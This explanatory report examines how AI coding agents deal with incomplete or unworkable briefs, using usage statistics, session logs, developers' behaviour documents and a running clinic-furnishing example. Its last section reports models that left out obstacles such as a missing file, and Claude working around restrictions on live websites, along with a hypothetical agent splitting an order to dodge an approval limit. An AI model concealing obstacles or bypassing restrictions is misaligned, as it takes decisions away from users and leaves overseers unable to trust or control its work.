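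More experienced users check fewer of an agent's individual steps but interrupt it more often. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and much more experienced users did so in around 9%. Newer users let the agent act without approving anything in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure was over 40%. Anthropic explains that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble. They may also give the agent harder work, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start.

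An agent that guesses instead of asking usually wastes little time, even when it guesses wrong. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so the user can quickly see and correct a mistake. By the value-of-information rule, many of the questions these agents didn't ask weren't worth asking. A wrong guess can waste much more time in the longest turns, and by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

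Some actions also can't be undone. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where a brief can leave out the most. Anthropic thinks these figures overstate human involvement.

Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. These interruptions come from a safety check that blocks risky actions. In most cases the check sends the agent the reason for the block, and the agent finds a safer way to continue without involving the user. The 7% therefore doesn't measure how often the agent asks what the user wants. Cursor also counts chats, while the other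 two studies count turns.

### Sessions that end without a complaint

A session log records what the user typed, and researchers have to infer what the user wanted. Silence is especially hard to interpret because the user may be satisfied, may have missed a problem, or may have given up.

In SWE-chat, an AI model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. People who rated 100 of the sessions gave similar scores, but they, like the model, saw only the conversation. The collection may also be missing sessions that users abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would drop from 73 to 59.

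Suppose the clinic's manager asks for a furniture plan, has the agent swap two chairs, and says thank you. Any rater would score that session highly. Six months later, patients might be complaining just as much because they still don't know how long they will wait, but the session log wouldn't include that. Mistaken requirements are very hard to detect in such logs unless the user discovers the mistake before the conversation ends.

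The users also differ from the manager, who furnishes one waiting room in ten years and has neither practice at briefing nor a quick way to test the result. The SWE-chat sessions come from early adopters who agreed to publish them, and about 69% of the sessions are from Claude Code. Anthropic later put the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so many of these people have had a lot of practice briefing an agent. They can also run the software to see whether it works. Anthropic warns that its findings may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

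### What developers tell their models to do

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and three of these documents deal with requests that are incomplete or can't be met as written. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The revised version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the first as "the foundation of this approach".

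*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the changes between the old and new versions of the spec. According to the article, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should cover the likely readings where it can. It should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, or who might want to pursue an opportunity they haven't seen. Where necessary, it should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

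The Spec also warns against following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases its user didn't foresee. A model makes the opposite error when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and replaces the user's judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, the model can tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

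An agent that followed these rules at the clinic would tell the manager that most of the complaint forms are about waiting, then furnish the room if the manager still wanted furniture. Of the four modes of designer, this is closest to the expert/artist, who has some influence over the problem and much freedom in the solution. A collaborator joins before there is a brief, whereas the agent can question the task but usually only after the user has settled on it.

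A new part of the Spec deals with memory and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade press, calls this the most interesting change for companies that build agents on OpenAI's models. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about the user without generalising too far or overriding the details of the current request. For example, if the manager once asked for a bright poster about children's vaccinations, the agent shouldn't assume that the waiting room should be yellow.

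These rules may not settle the hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model, or the reader, what to do when the considerations really conflict. The rules also don't describe what current models do. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In its equivalent document, the constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too freely. Mowshowitz sees the two documents as different in kind, with OpenAI setting out principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue, but they give much the same guidance on incomplete briefs. An agent that read too literally would be a technician, who only draws the chairs where the manager says. One that read too freely would buy screens without asking, which goes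 beyond all four modes. Between these limits, the model chooses a mode by judging each request, so a user who wants a technician, or something closer to a collaborator, should say so.

Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026, a model must fail a task if it can't finish without working around the rules. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

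None of the four modes matches this rule well. The technician is equally deferential but is there to deliver the job as specified, whereas Microsoft's agent may have to hand it back undone. This can help the client. If every wipe-clean chair costs more than the clinic can afford, an agent that stops and reports the conflict lets the manager raise the budget or accept fewer seats. An agent that orders fabric chairs without saying so makes a poor choice that should have been the manager's. However, the rule covers only stated requirements, so an agent that hasn't been told about the ban on fabric could order fabric chairs without breaking it.

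### When the work is blocked

Under all three documents, an agent that can't do what the client asked should return the problem to the client. Two reports from autumn 2026 describe models that did not do this.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) compares the GPT-6.2 models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to tell the user about obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

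Suppose the clinic's agent can't open the folder of complaint forms. It relies on the brief, which attributes the complaints to the dated room, and delivers a handsome furniture plan without mentioning the folder. The manager knows the agent was supposed to read the forms and will reasonably assume that they supported the plan. The mistaken belief that the room is the problem will then seem to have evidence behind it.

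OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models often had the information and left it out, since an instruction couldn't make them report an obstacle they hadn't noticed. Users of other agents could likewise ask for a list of everything the agent couldn't open, find or finish. Such a list takes less work than listing every assumption, and it should usually be short enough to read.

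Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A restriction often reflects a requirement that nobody put in the brief. If the clinic's supplier account blocks orders above £5,000, a doctor probably has to approve large purchases. An agent that splits a £9,000 order in two bypasses the only sign of that requirement, and the manager may not learn that approval was needed until the doctor sees the bill. A human designer who ran into the limit would most likely have phoned the clinic.

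Microsoft's draft rule would forbid the split order. OpenAI's revised Spec similarly forbids a model from getting around a restriction by delegating the action or taking an indirect route. Under the Spec, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This is a sensible precaution for an agent being evaluated while connected to the live internet.

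Neither report shows how often agents fail in these ways for ordinary customers. OpenAI's result comes from its own tests, and Anthropic's cases come from evaluations and use by its own staff. Both companies also chose what to look for and what to publish, so a developer that published nothing would appear to have no such failures. Anthropic's figures on Claude's questions call for the same caution, because the company trains Claude to ask and urges other developers to do likewise. Its privacy rules also prevent it from reading the underlying sessions, so it relies on Claude to classify them. Outside researchers can check SWE-chat more easily, and Liu and colleagues did so by counting the missing requirements in 100 of its sessions.
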